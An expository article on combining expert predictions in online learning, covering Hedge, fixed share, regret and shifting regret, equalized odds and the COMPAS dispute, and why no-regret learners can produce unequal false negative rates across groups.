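# Why a learner that is too accurate can have unequal error rates across groups

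## Combining predictors while keeping groups equal

In the machine learning problem called prediction with expert advice, an algorithm, the learner, makes a long series of predictions, using a fixed set of existing predictors called experts. An expert may be a person, a statistical model, a rule of thumb or a medical test. Nobody knows at the start which experts are good, so the learner shifts weight towards those that have done well so far. For example, *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) uses large language models as experts, with weights that change after each response. The usual aim is to finish with about as few errors as the best expert.

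Predictions are often about people, and then a second aim is to keep errors from falling more heavily on one group than on another. In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) asked whether a learner can combine experts that each have the same error rate in every group, do as well as the best expert, and still keep error rates equal across groups. The combined predictions may have unequal error rates even though each expert's are equal. A learner that beats the best expert can produce more inequality than one that only matches it.

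In the same year, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that, in a different setting, fair components can combine into an unfair system. In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a grocery advertiser compete for a single slot on a web page. Suppose two users are equally qualified for the job. The grocery advertiser bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The job advertiser treats the users equally, bidding for each with probability 0.5. The first user then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The unfairness in this example arises because two different tasks compete for the same slot. Blum and colleagues consider only one task, in which all the experts predict the same thing and only their weights change.

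### What happens in each round

Suppose a clinic must guess whether each patient's infection is bacterial before the patient leaves. We assume, somewhat optimistically, that the laboratory determines whether it was before the next patient arrives. There are $d$ experts and $T$ rounds, and round $t$ goes as follows.

1. A patient arrives from a known group $g(t)$.
2. The learner spreads probability over the experts, putting $p_f^t$ on expert $f$. It has the record of earlier rounds to go on and, if the rules allow, the patient's group. A learner that ignores the group is *group-unaware*.
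3. The outcome $y(t)$ appears: positive (bacterial) or negative (not bacterial). Each expert has meanwhile made its own prediction.
4. Each expert incurs a loss $\ell_f^t$ between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all these losses. Its own loss is the weighted average $\sum_f p_f^t \ell_f^t$.

When predictions are either right or wrong, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose a learner gives a weight of 0.7 to an expert who turns out right and 0.3 to one who turns out wrong. Its loss is 0.3, which is its chance of error if it picks one expert at random using those weights as probabilities.

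The protocol does not specify how outcomes are generated. Most of statistics assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that past data are representative of the future. This assumption often fails for successive decisions about people. Infection rates vary with seasons and outbreaks, and loan repayments depend on the economy. Decisions can also change later outcomes, as when granting a loan affects whether the borrower can repay the next one. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models this effect in lending, where a successful loan brings the bank a profit and also raises the borrower's credit score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) evaluates each lending rule by the population it produces, since a loan may pay for training that leads to a raise, or it may become a debt the borrower cannot repay. *Performative Prediction*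 (2023) recounts an older argument by the economist Oskar Morgenstern that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach causes activity that alters the outcome it was meant to predict.

Nobody has a reliable statistical model of all this, so the theory assumes none. It lets the outcomes follow any pattern, even if an opponent who knows the learner's whole algorithm picks it to hurt the learner. The field calls whatever produces the outcomes the *adversary*. An oblivious adversary fixes its plan in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what has happened so far. The learner can't rely on ordinary estimation because, as Orabona (2019) explains in *Online Learning*, the adversary can change how the data arise as soon as the learner acts on an estimate.

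Assuming an adversary lets us prove guarantees that hold for every sequence of patients, including benign ones. The assumption is less useful for negative results. A clinic has little to fear from a learner that fails only on a contrived sequence, so we have to check how contrived the sequence is in any impossibility result.

Step 4 is a strong assumption because it requires the learner to see the true outcome whatever it predicted. The laboratory tests every patient, but a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues account for this missing information in one of their two measures of the lender's cost. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's textbook gives another example, a spam filter that hears from users only about the emails it let through. The theory in this form therefore fits diagnosis or speech recognition better than credit,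 even though credit is the standard example in work on fairness.

### Loss and regret

Against an adversary no learner can promise a low loss. If all the experts are bad, so is any mixture of them. What a learner can promise is a loss not much above that of the best expert, and the measure for this is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the single expert who turns out best over the whole sequence:

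$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{f}p_f^t\,\ell_f^t\;-\;\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_f^t .$$

Suppose that over 1,000 patients one expert makes 250 errors, another makes 220, and the learner's total loss is 230. The learner's regret is 10, or 0.01 per patient. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the losses are. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret may keep rising. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* proves a regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln d}$ for standard multiplicative-weights learners, which shrink an expert's weight by a constant factor per unit of loss. With ten experts ($d = 10$), the bound is about 300 extra errors in 10,000 rounds (3 per cent) and about 3,000 in a million (0.3 per cent).

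Regret can also be negative, because the learner can change experts midway and the benchmark cannot. If the learner in the example had finished with a loss of 200, its regret would have been −20.

No learner could keep up with the best *sequence* of experts, which is free to change in every round. Blum and Mansour describe an adversary that looks at the learner's probabilities in each round, then gives a loss of 0 to the expert with the least weight and a loss of 1 to all the others. With two experts, the learner loses at least half a point per round, while the best sequence, known only afterwards, loses nothing. The learner is therefore compared with a single fixed expert, a benchmark modest enough to reach. Shifting regret uses a benchmark between these two, which can change experts a few times.

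Blum and colleagues mostly work with a looser measure, *approximate regret*, which allows a factor $1+\varepsilon$ on the expert's loss:

$$\mathrm{ApxReg}_{\varepsilon,T}(f)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h}p_h^t\,\ell_h^t\;-\;(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_f^t .$$

Here $f$ is the expert in the comparison and $h$ ranges over all the experts. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner that lost 230 against an expert's 220 has an approximate regret of 230 − 242 = −12, which easily meets the requirement. Typical learners keep approximate regret below a constant times $\ln(d)/\varepsilon$, a bound that does not grow with $T$. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(d)/T}$ recovers the ordinary regret bound, because the slack, $\varepsilon$ times the expert's loss, is then at most $\varepsilon T=\sqrt{T\ln d}$, and $\ln(d)/\varepsilon$ equals the same amount. Every no-regret learner also has vanishing approximate regret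 for any fixed $\varepsilon$, so a proof that all learners with vanishing approximate regret must fail also covers the no-regret ones.

### Error rates in a group

"The same error rate" can mean several things. Suppose the clinic has seen 100 patients from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Predicted bacterial | Predicted not bacterial |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, bacterial | 40 | 10 |
| Group A, not bacterial | 5 | 45 |
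| Group B, bacterial | 45 | 5 |
| Group B, not bacterial | 10 | 40 |

A group's *error rate* is the share of its members whose outcomes the clinic predicted wrongly. It is 15 per cent in both groups. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a positive true outcome who received a negative prediction. It is 20 per cent in group A (10 of 50) and 10 per cent in group B (5 of 50). The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative true outcome who received a positive prediction. It is 10 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

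So the clinic satisfies *equal error rates*, which requires average loss to be the same in every group, whatever kind of error causes it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced a different criterion, *equalized odds*, which requires groups to have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. The clinic violates this criterion because patients with a bacterial infection go home untreated twice as often in group A as in group B.

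Conversely, two groups can have the same false negative and false positive rates but different overall error rates. Suppose both groups have a false negative rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, but 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other have bacterial infections. The overall error rates are then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 per cent and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 per cent. Neither criterion implies the other. Blum and colleagues recommend equal error rates for settings where every mistake does about the same harm to the person and counts about the same in the overall score.

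### Fair in isolation, fair in composition

Each of these measures is an average loss over some set of rounds. For a measure $M$ and a group $g$, write $S_g$ for the rounds that count: all the rounds with a member of $g$ for the error rate, only those with a positive outcome for the false negative rate. Expert $f$ has the rate

$$M_f(g)=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{t\in S_g}\ell_f^t ,$$

and is *fair in isolation* if this is the same for every group, on every sequence. An expert that always predicts "not bacterial" passes for both parts of equalized odds. Its false negative rate is 100 per cent everywhere and its false positive rate is zero everywhere. It is useless, but equally useless to all. For the error rate it passes only if bacterial infections are equally common in the groups.

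Real predictors rarely meet such a strict condition, and Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They make it deliberately, so that any inequality that still appears cannot have come from the experts.

The learner's own rate has the weighted loss in place of the expert's:

$$M_L(g)=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{t\in S_g}\sum_f p_f^t\,\ell_f^t .$$

Given experts that are fair in isolation, the learner is $\alpha$-*fair in composition* if, for every pair of groups, the expected values of $M_L(g)$ and $M_L(g')$ differ by at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the gap can be at most five percentage points. This must hold against every adversary for which the expected number of relevant rounds, even in the smaller group of any pair, grows in proportion to $T$. Without that condition, any learner could fail because of bad luck on a group with three members. The rates cover the whole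 run, so a few early mistakes barely change them.

### Why the order of arrival matters

If the patients were independent draws from one distribution, the learner could simply watch the experts for a while, pick the one with the fewest errors and follow it from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its true mean, about 1,520 rounds are enough to measure the error rates of ten experts simultaneously to within five percentage points, with 99 per cent certainty. A thousand experts would take about 2,440 rounds, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, $d$. Once the learner follows a single expert, it has that expert's error rates, which are equal across groups by assumption, and the trial period's share of the run approaches zero as the run gets longer.

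Hardt and colleagues point out that, for a fixed distribution, equalized odds becomes easier to achieve as the predictor becomes more accurate, and that a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

The remaining difficulty is the order in which people arrive. If any fixed sequence of patients is shuffled at random, the problem is practically the easy one again. The formula for $M_L(g)$ shows why order matters. If the learner used the same weights in every round, its rate in each group would be the same weighted average of the experts' rates, $\sum_f p_f M_f(g)$, and the groups would be exactly equal. But a learner has to change its weights to learn, so its rate in each group depends on when that group's members arrive.

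Suppose there are two experts. In each group, only the first is right for half of the patients and only the second is right for the other half, so both experts have an error rate of 50 per cent in both groups. Now suppose patients in group A happen to arrive when the learner has 0.8 of its weight on the expert who is about to be right, and patients in group B arrive when it has 0.8 on the expert who is about to be wrong. The learner's error rate is then 20 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. Whether an adversary can cause anything like this depends on how the learner changes its weights.

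## Learners that match the best expert and learners that beat it, 1994 to 2016

Before 2018, researchers mostly ranked online learners by how far their loss could rise above a benchmark. They preferred a smaller gap, or the same gap above a more demanding benchmark. By that standard, a learner that keeps up when the best expert changes is better than one that only matches the best single expert, and Blum and colleagues report that the field considered it superior. Few people asked how far a learner's loss could fall below the best expert's, and the most common learner's loss cannot fall below it.

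### Multiplicative weights and Hedge

The standard learner for this problem is multiplicative weights. Every expert $f$ starts with weight $w_f^1=1$. In round $t$ the learner does the following.

1. It adds up the weights, $W_t=\sum_f w_f^t$, and puts probability $p_f^t=w_f^t/W_t$ on expert $f$.
2. It sees the losses $\ell_f^t$.
3. It multiplies each expert's weight by $(1-\eta)^{\ell_f^t}$.

The *learning rate* $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1/2. With $\eta=0.1$, each error reduces an expert's weight by 10%. An expert with ten more errors than another has about 0.35 times the other's weight, and one with fifty more has about 0.005 times. The weight never reaches zero, so an expert that starts badly can recover.

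Blum and colleagues trace the adversarial version of the problem to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. Freund and Schapire's learner, Hedge, multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_f^t}$ instead of $(1-\eta)^{\ell_f^t}$. The two learners differ only in the scale of the rate, because $(1-\eta)^{\ell}$ equals $e^{-\eta'\ell}$ when $\eta'=-\ln(1-\eta)$. For example, multiplying by 0.9 per error is Hedge with a rate of about 0.105.

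If $L_f$ is the total loss of expert $f$ so far, Hedge's probabilities are

$$p_f=\frac{e^{-\eta L_f}}{\sum_h e^{-\eta L_h}} .$$

An expert's weight depends only on its total number of errors. Two experts that have each made 30 errors have equal weight, even if one made all its errors last year and the other made them all this week.

### Why the loss stays close to the best expert's

The upper bound on the learner's loss comes from following the total weight $W_t$. Write $\hat\ell^t$ for the learner's loss in round $t$ and $\hat L$ for its total loss over all $T$ rounds. For any $x$ between 0 and 1, $(1-\eta)^x\le 1-\eta x$, because the left side is a convex curve, the right side is a straight line, and the two meet at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Applying this to every expert gives

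$$W_{t+1}=\sum_f w_f^t(1-\eta)^{\ell_f^t}\;\le\;\sum_f w_f^t(1-\eta\ell_f^t)=W_t\,(1-\eta\hat\ell^t).$$

So whenever the learner has a large loss, the total weight shrinks by a large factor. The total starts at $d$, the number of experts, and $1-x\le e^{-x}$, so after $T$ rounds

$$W_{T+1}\le d\,e^{-\eta\hat L}.$$

On the other hand, the total weight is at least the weight of any single expert, which is $(1-\eta)^{L_f}$. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

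$$\hat L\;\le\;\frac{-\ln(1-\eta)}{\eta}\,L_f+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}\;\le\;(1+\eta)\,L_f+\frac{\ln d}{\eta}.$$

The last step uses $-\ln(1-\eta)\le\eta+\eta^2$, which holds for $\eta\le 1/2$. The bound holds for every expert, including the best one. Setting $\eta=\varepsilon$ gives the bound of $\ln(d)/\varepsilon$ on approximate regret from the previous section.

Raising the learning rate increases the first term and decreases the second. Suppose there are ten experts and the best of them makes 2,200 errors in 10,000 rounds. With $\eta=0.1$ the bound is 2,420 + 23 = 2,443. With $\eta=0.01$ it is 2,222 + 230 = 2,452, because a slower learner takes longer to find the best expert. The best rate is about 0.032, which gives a bound of 2,342, or 142 more errors than the best expert makes. Setting this rate in advance requires a rough estimate of how many errors the best expert will make.

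### Why the loss never falls below the best expert's

Nothing in that proof rules out a loss far below the best expert's on some lucky sequence. But Hedge never achieves one, and we can prove it by following the total weight again with the inequalities reversed. In each round

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_f p_f^t\,e^{-\eta\ell_f^t}\;\ge\;e^{-\eta\hat\ell^t},$$

because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Multiplying over all rounds gives $W_{T+1}\ge d\,e^{-\eta\hat L}$. If the best expert's total loss is $L^*$, none of the $d$ final weights exceeds $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $W_{T+1}\le d\,e^{-\eta L^*}$. Therefore $\hat L\ge L^*$. Hedge's regret is zero or positive on every sequence, however favourable.

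Together with the upper bound, this keeps the learner's total loss within a narrow range. For example, if the better of two experts makes 500 errors, and the learner multiplies an expert's weight by $1-\eta$ each time that expert errs, with $\eta=0.037$, then the learner's total loss is between 500 and about 537, regardless of the order of the errors.

In work from 2012, with a journal version in 2016, Eyal Gofer and Yishay Mansour considered learners whose weights are a continuous function of the experts' cumulative losses. They showed that such a learner never has negative regret, on any sequence, if and only if that function is the gradient of a concave function $\Phi$, which they call a potential. This means that each expert's weight is the slope of $\Phi$ in the direction of that expert's cumulative loss.

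The "if" direction has a short proof. Let $L^t$ be the list of the experts' totals after round $t$, with $L^0=0$. A concave function lies on or below each of its tangent planes. Using the tangent at $L^{t-1}$,

$$\Phi(L^t)-\Phi(L^{t-1})\;\le\;\nabla\Phi(L^{t-1})\cdot(L^t-L^{t-1})=\sum_f p_f^t\,\ell_f^t=\hat\ell^t .$$

The gradient at $L^{t-1}$ is the list of weights that the learner uses in round $t$, and the change in the totals is the list of losses in that round. Summing over rounds gives $\hat L\ge\Phi(L^T)-\Phi(0)$. Now use the tangent at the final point $L^T$ and evaluate it at zero:

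$$\Phi(L^T)-\Phi(0)\;\ge\;\nabla\Phi(L^T)\cdot L^T .$$

The right side is a weighted average of the experts' final totals, so it is at least the smallest of them, and hence $\hat L\ge L^*$. For Hedge, the potential is the rescaled logarithm of the total weight, $\Phi(L)=-\tfrac1\eta\ln\left(\tfrac1d\sum_f e^{-\eta L_f}\right)$, so the direct proof above is a special case.

The proof of the "only if" direction allows both positive and negative losses, so the experts' totals can go round a loop. Each expert's net loss around the loop is zero, so a learner that never has negative regret can't have a negative total. If the steps are very small, going round the loop backwards reverses the sign of the learner's total, so the total can't be positive either. It is therefore zero around every loop, which is the condition for the weights to be the gradient of some function. Applying the requirement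 that regret is never negative to a single step from one point to another and back shows that the function is concave.

Many standard learners meet the condition. One large family consists of regularized leader-following methods, which choose the weights $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_f p_f L_f+\frac{1}{\eta}R(p).$$

The first term favours the expert with the lowest total so far. The second is a convex penalty $R$ that keeps the learner from moving all its weight to that expert at once. Let $\Phi(L)$ be the minimum value of this expression. For each fixed $p$ the expression is a linear function of the totals, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so $\Phi$ is concave. The gradient of $\Phi$ is the minimising $p$, so the theorem applies. Hedge is the case $R(p)=\sum_f p_f\ln p_f$.

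Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, use a more general argument to show again that these learners have non-negative regret. They note that this also holds without any penalty, for a learner that follows the current leader, though that learner can still do very badly because an adversary can change the leader in every round. The theorem requires a fixed learning rate, and a learner whose rate changes over time can have slightly lower loss than the best expert.

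### Following a change of best expert

If a clinic sees mostly respiratory infections in the winter half of the year and different illnesses in the other half, one diagnostic rule may be best in winter and another in summer. The best single rule for the whole year could then be mediocre in both seasons. A learner that matches that rule satisfies the ordinary regret bound, but patients would still have been better off if the clinic had changed rules in spring.

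*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addresses the case in which the best expert may change over time. It divides the sequence of rounds into segments, each with its own best expert. The learner does not know where the segments begin or end, and the goal is to keep its total loss little more than the combined losses of the best experts on their own segments. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) call competing with the best sequence of experts a common extension of the original framework.

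The measure is shifting regret, also known as tracking regret. If $f(1),\dots,f(T)$ is a sequence of experts that changes at most $m$ times, then

$$\mathrm{ShiftReg}_{m,T}=\hat L-\min_{f(1),\dots,f(T)}\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_{f(t)}^t ,$$

with the minimum taken over all such sequences. With $m=0$ this is ordinary regret. With larger $m$ the benchmark can only improve, so a given bound on shifting regret is a stronger guarantee than the same bound on ordinary regret.

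One could treat every possible sequence of experts as an expert and run Hedge on all of them, but with ten experts, 10,000 rounds and exactly three changes there are about $1.2\times10^{15}$ such sequences. Herbster and Warmuth's method, fixed share, adds one step to Hedge and needs only one weight per expert and a constant amount of work per weight in each round. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) uses the following form of the update after each round.

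1. *Loss update.* Apply Hedge to the current probabilities:
$$v_f^{t+1}=\frac{p_f^t\,e^{-\eta\ell_f^t}}{\sum_h p_h^t\,e^{-\eta\ell_h^t}} .$$
2. *Sharing.* Take a small fraction $\rho$ of all the weight and divide it equally among the $d$ experts:
$$p_f^{t+1}=(1-\rho)\,v_f^{t+1}+\frac{\rho}{d} .$$

*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) points out that in the original version each expert gives its share only to the other experts. This makes no real difference, because an expert that also gives to itself just gives away a little less.

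The sharing step keeps every expert's probability at or above $\rho/d$. Under plain Hedge, an expert that has done badly for a long time has almost no weight and can need an equally long run of successes to recover. Under fixed share, it starts its recovery from at least $\rho/d$. *Projection update* is a variant that imposes such a minimum directly. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes fixed share and projection update as the two classic methods, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that they have essentially the same guarantee.

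Their proof for fixed share tracks the weight of whichever expert the benchmark is using. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality, for every expert $f$ and every round,

$$\hat\ell^t\;\le\;\ell_f^t+\frac1\eta\ln\frac{v_f^{t+1}}{p_f^t}+\frac\eta8 .$$

So if the learner does much worse than expert $f$ in some round, that expert's weight must grow by a large factor. But the weight starts at $1/d$ and can never exceed 1, so its logarithm can grow by at most $\ln d$ in total, unless something pushes it down again. The sharing step does push it down, by a factor of at least $1-\rho$, which allows a further $\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ in each round. A switch by the benchmark moves the accounting to a new expert, whose weight may be as low as $\rho/d$, and this allows up to $\ln(d/\rho)$ more. Adding everything up,

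$$\mathrm{ShiftReg}_{m,T}\le\frac1\eta\left[\ln d+m\ln\frac d\rho+(T-1-m)\ln\frac1{1-\rho}\right]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The sharing rate that minimises this bound is $m/(T-1)$, or about one part in a thousand if we expect one switch in a thousand rounds. With good choices of both rates, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtain

$$\mathrm{ShiftReg}_{m,T}\le\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\,T}{2}\left(\ln d+\ln\frac{eT}{m+1}\right)} .$$

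For ten experts and three switches, this is about 470 extra errors in 10,000 rounds (4.7 per cent) and about 5,600 in a million (0.56 per cent). As with ordinary regret, the excess per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the number of switches stays small by comparison.

Herbster and Warmuth give a much smaller bound, proportional to $m\ln d+m\ln(T/m)$, for loss functions with enough curvature, such as squared error. For those losses the term $\eta T/8$ disappears, so a high learning rate doesn't add to the bound in every round. The weighted right-or-wrong losses in this problem are linear in the weights, so the square-root bound applies here.

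Good choices of $\eta$ and $\rho$ depend on the number of rounds and the number of switches, which a clinic would not know in advance. In 2015, Luo and Schapire produced a method that does not need these settings, according to *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*.

### One switch in a thousand rounds

The two learners can behave differently, as an example with two experts and 1,000 patients shows. Expert 1 is right about the first 500 patients and wrong about the rest. Expert 2 is wrong about the first 500 and right about the rest. Each expert has an error rate of 50 per cent, so the best single expert does too.

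Start with Hedge. Let $k$ be expert 1's lead, the number of errors by which expert 2's total exceeds its own. Hedge's weight on expert 1 is then $p(k)=1/(1+e^{-\eta k})$, which increases with the lead. In the first half the lead climbs from 0 to 500, and in the second half it falls back to 0. When it climbs from $k$ to $k+1$, expert 2 is wrong and the learner loses $1-p(k)$. When it later falls from $k+1$ to $k$, expert 1 is wrong and the learner loses $p(k+1)$. Together these two rounds cost

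$$1+p(k+1)-p(k),$$

which is slightly more than 1. Each expert makes exactly one error in the same two rounds. Whatever Hedge saves on the way up by trusting expert 1, it pays back with a little extra on the way down. Adding up the pairs for $k=0,\dots,n-1$, with $n=500$, makes all but the first and last terms cancel:

$$\hat L=n+p(n)-p(0)=n+\frac12-\frac1{1+e^{\eta n}} .$$

This is about 500.5 for any usual learning rate. A higher rate only moves losses from the first half to the second.

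For fixed share, take $\eta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.001$. The table gives the total losses.

| | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Expert 2 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Hedge, $\eta=0.03$ | 23.4 | 477.1 | 500.5 |
| Hedge, $\eta=0.5$ | 1.6 | 498.9 | 500.5 |
| Fixed share, $\eta=0.5$, $\rho=0.001$ | 2.3 | 13.5 | 15.8 |

In the first half, the two learners with $\eta=0.5$ perform almost equally well. Both incur most of their first-half loss in the first twenty rounds, while learning that expert 1 is better. Fixed share then keeps losing about 0.0013 per round because it always leaves a little weight on expert 2.

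Fixed share recovers from the switch much faster than Hedge, mainly because it keeps a small weight on expert 2. At the switch, Hedge with $\eta=0.5$ has a weight of about $10^{-109}$ on expert 2. Each error by expert 1 multiplies the odds in favour of expert 2 by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, but it takes 500 such errors to make the weights equal again. Expert 1 has more than nine tenths of the weight until the last four of those 500 rounds. Under fixed share, expert 2 has a weight of 0.0013 at the switch, more than half the weight after 13 rounds, and 94 per cent after 18. Fixed share loses about 12.9 in the first 30 rounds after the switch and only 0.6 in the remaining 470.

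Fixed share has an error rate of 1.6 per cent on a sequence where each expert is wrong half the time. Its ordinary regret is 15.8 − 500, or about −484, while Hedge's is 0.5. Following the right expert and switching once gives no errors, so the shifting regret of fixed share is 15.8. The general bound for these settings is about 81, of which 62.5 comes from $\eta T/8$. That term allows for the learner's weight being evenly split between a right and a wrong expert in every round. Here the weight is close to evenly split only at the start and for a few rounds after the switch.

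The example is deliberately extreme, since real experts are rarely right 500 times in a row. If the best expert made occasional errors, a rate as high as 0.5 would make the learner overreact to them. But no learner can have both guarantees, whether or not it uses fixed share and whatever its settings. On this sequence, a learner that never has negative regret must lose at least 500, while one with small shifting regret must lose far less. Guzmán and colleagues similarly conclude that the broad class of methods they study can't have low shifting regret, because these methods can't do much better than the best single expert.

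The Gofer–Mansour theorem does not apply to fixed share, because fixed share's weights depend on the order of the losses as well as their totals. Recent losses count for more, because the sharing step gradually reduces the advantage an expert gained long ago.

### What a learner pays for being able to switch

Fixed share has a higher loss than Hedge when the best expert never changes. If expert 1 were right in all 1,000 rounds, Hedge with $\eta=0.5$ would lose 1.6 and fixed share about 2.9. If the sharing rate $\rho$ stays fixed, this difference grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a learner has to use a smaller $\rho$ in a longer run to remain no-regret. For the clinic, however, about one additional error per thousand patients seems worth accepting to avoid nearly 500 errors when the best expert changes.

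The same sharing step also limits regret over shorter periods. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider *adaptive regret*, the largest regret in any stretch of consecutive rounds up to a chosen length. With two experts and stretches of up to 500 rounds, suitably tuned fixed share keeps adaptive regret to about 44. Hedge with $\eta=0.5$ has a regret of only half an error over the full 1,000 rounds of the example, but its regret in the second half is about 499, because it is almost always wrong there while expert 2 makes no errors.

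Later work has extended the idea to conditions that return, as seasons do, so that the best sequence switches often but only among a few experts. Methods with a "memory" bring back experts that did well in the past, but their earlier guarantees were better than that of fixed share only when the best sequence had far fewer experts than switches. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* removes most of this restriction. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends tracking from a finite set of experts to an infinite one and uses it to detect when the source of a stream of data has changed.

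By 2016, the case for learners with low shifting regret was strong. They could do far better than the best single expert when conditions changed, and only slightly worse when conditions stayed the same. Blum and colleagues also mention advantages in game theory. To their knowledge, their 2018 paper gave the first application in which such a learner might be less desirable, because of its effect on error rates in different groups.

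## Why no-regret learners cannot keep false negative rates equal, 2016 to 2018

A learner can have unequal error rates across groups even if it doesn't beat the best expert. Every no-regret learner has unequal false negative rates on some sequence, even when each expert's rate is the same in every group. Blum and colleagues proved this in 2018 for learners that ignore group membership and, when one group is a minority, for learners that use it. Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates as well as equal false positive rates, so no-regret learners can't guarantee it either.

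### Equalized odds and the dispute over recidivism scores

When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in 2016, a common alternative was *demographic parity*, under which a bank, for example, must approve the same share of applications from every group. They objected that a bank could meet this requirement by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another. This could happen by accident if the bank had little data on one of the groups. They also objected that demographic parity forbids even a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates.

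Equalized odds avoids both problems because it compares only people with the same true outcome. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, compares only people with the favourable outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to correct a predictor that violates the criterion. The correction changes some of the predictor's answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answer and the person's group. For a yes-or-no predictor and two groups there are four such probabilities, and a small linear program finds the best ones. But the program requires the frequency of each combination of group, prediction and outcome, and these frequencies aren't available in advance to a learner facing an adversary.

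The criterion became prominent because of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of how COMPAS was used in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people (*This Thing Called Fairness*, 2019). Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of rearrest regardless of race. Other critics of ProPublica argued that unequal error rates are not evidence of racial bias (*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, 2020).

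In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that if groups have different rates of rearrest, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable in each group must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of the people a tool labels high-risk are later rearrested, and the tool misses 40 per cent of the people who are rearrested. In a group of 100 where police rearrest 50, the tool flags 30 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50, so its false positive rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent. In a group of 100 where police rearrest 30, it flags 18 of those 30 and 12 of the other 70, so its false positive rate is 12/70, or 17 per cent.

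That conflict is between two definitions of fairness, and it disappears when the groups have equal rates of rearrest. The impossibility for online learners involves only one definition, and it can arise even when exactly half of each group has a positive outcome.

### A learner that ignores group

By the theorem for group-unaware learners, for any gap $\alpha$ below 3/8, an adversary can use just two experts to make the false negative rates of two groups differ by at least $\alpha$. The first expert always predicts negative. The second, the noisy expert, errs with probability $\beta$, slightly more than 1/4, whatever the patient's group or true outcome. Each expert has the same false negative rate in both groups (100 per cent for the first, $\beta$ for the noisy expert) and the same false positive rate in both groups (zero for the first, $\beta$ for the noisy expert).

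Patients from the two groups arrive at random in equal numbers. In the first half of the run, nobody in group B has a bacterial infection, and in the second half everybody in group B does. In group A, half of the patients who arrive in each half of the run have one. With 8,000 patients and $\beta=0.26$, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Rounds 1–4,000 | Rounds 4,001–8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, bacterial | 1,000 | 1,000 |
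| Group A, not bacterial | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Group B, bacterial | 0 | 2,000 |
| Group B, not bacterial | 2,000 | 0 |
| Errors of the always-negative expert | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors of the noisy expert | 1,040 | 1,040 |

In the first half the always-negative expert is slightly better, so a learner that minimises errors should follow it. If the learner instead followed the noisy expert, to avoid missing so many patients in group A, the adversary would give every remaining patient a negative outcome. The always-negative expert would then finish with only 1,000 errors, and the learner could never make up for the extra errors it had already made. The adversary can use the learner's algorithm to calculate before the run whether this change is necessary.

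Blum and colleagues set $\beta=1/4+\sqrt\varepsilon$. Suppose the learner's total weight on the noisy expert in the first half exceeds $\sqrt\varepsilon\,T$. Each unit of that weight adds $\sqrt\varepsilon$ more loss than it would on the always-negative expert, so the learner's loss exceeds that expert's $T/8$ by more than $\varepsilon T$. The approximate regret bound allows only $\varepsilon T/8$ of this excess. The rest, more than $7\varepsilon T/8$, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner is not no-regret.

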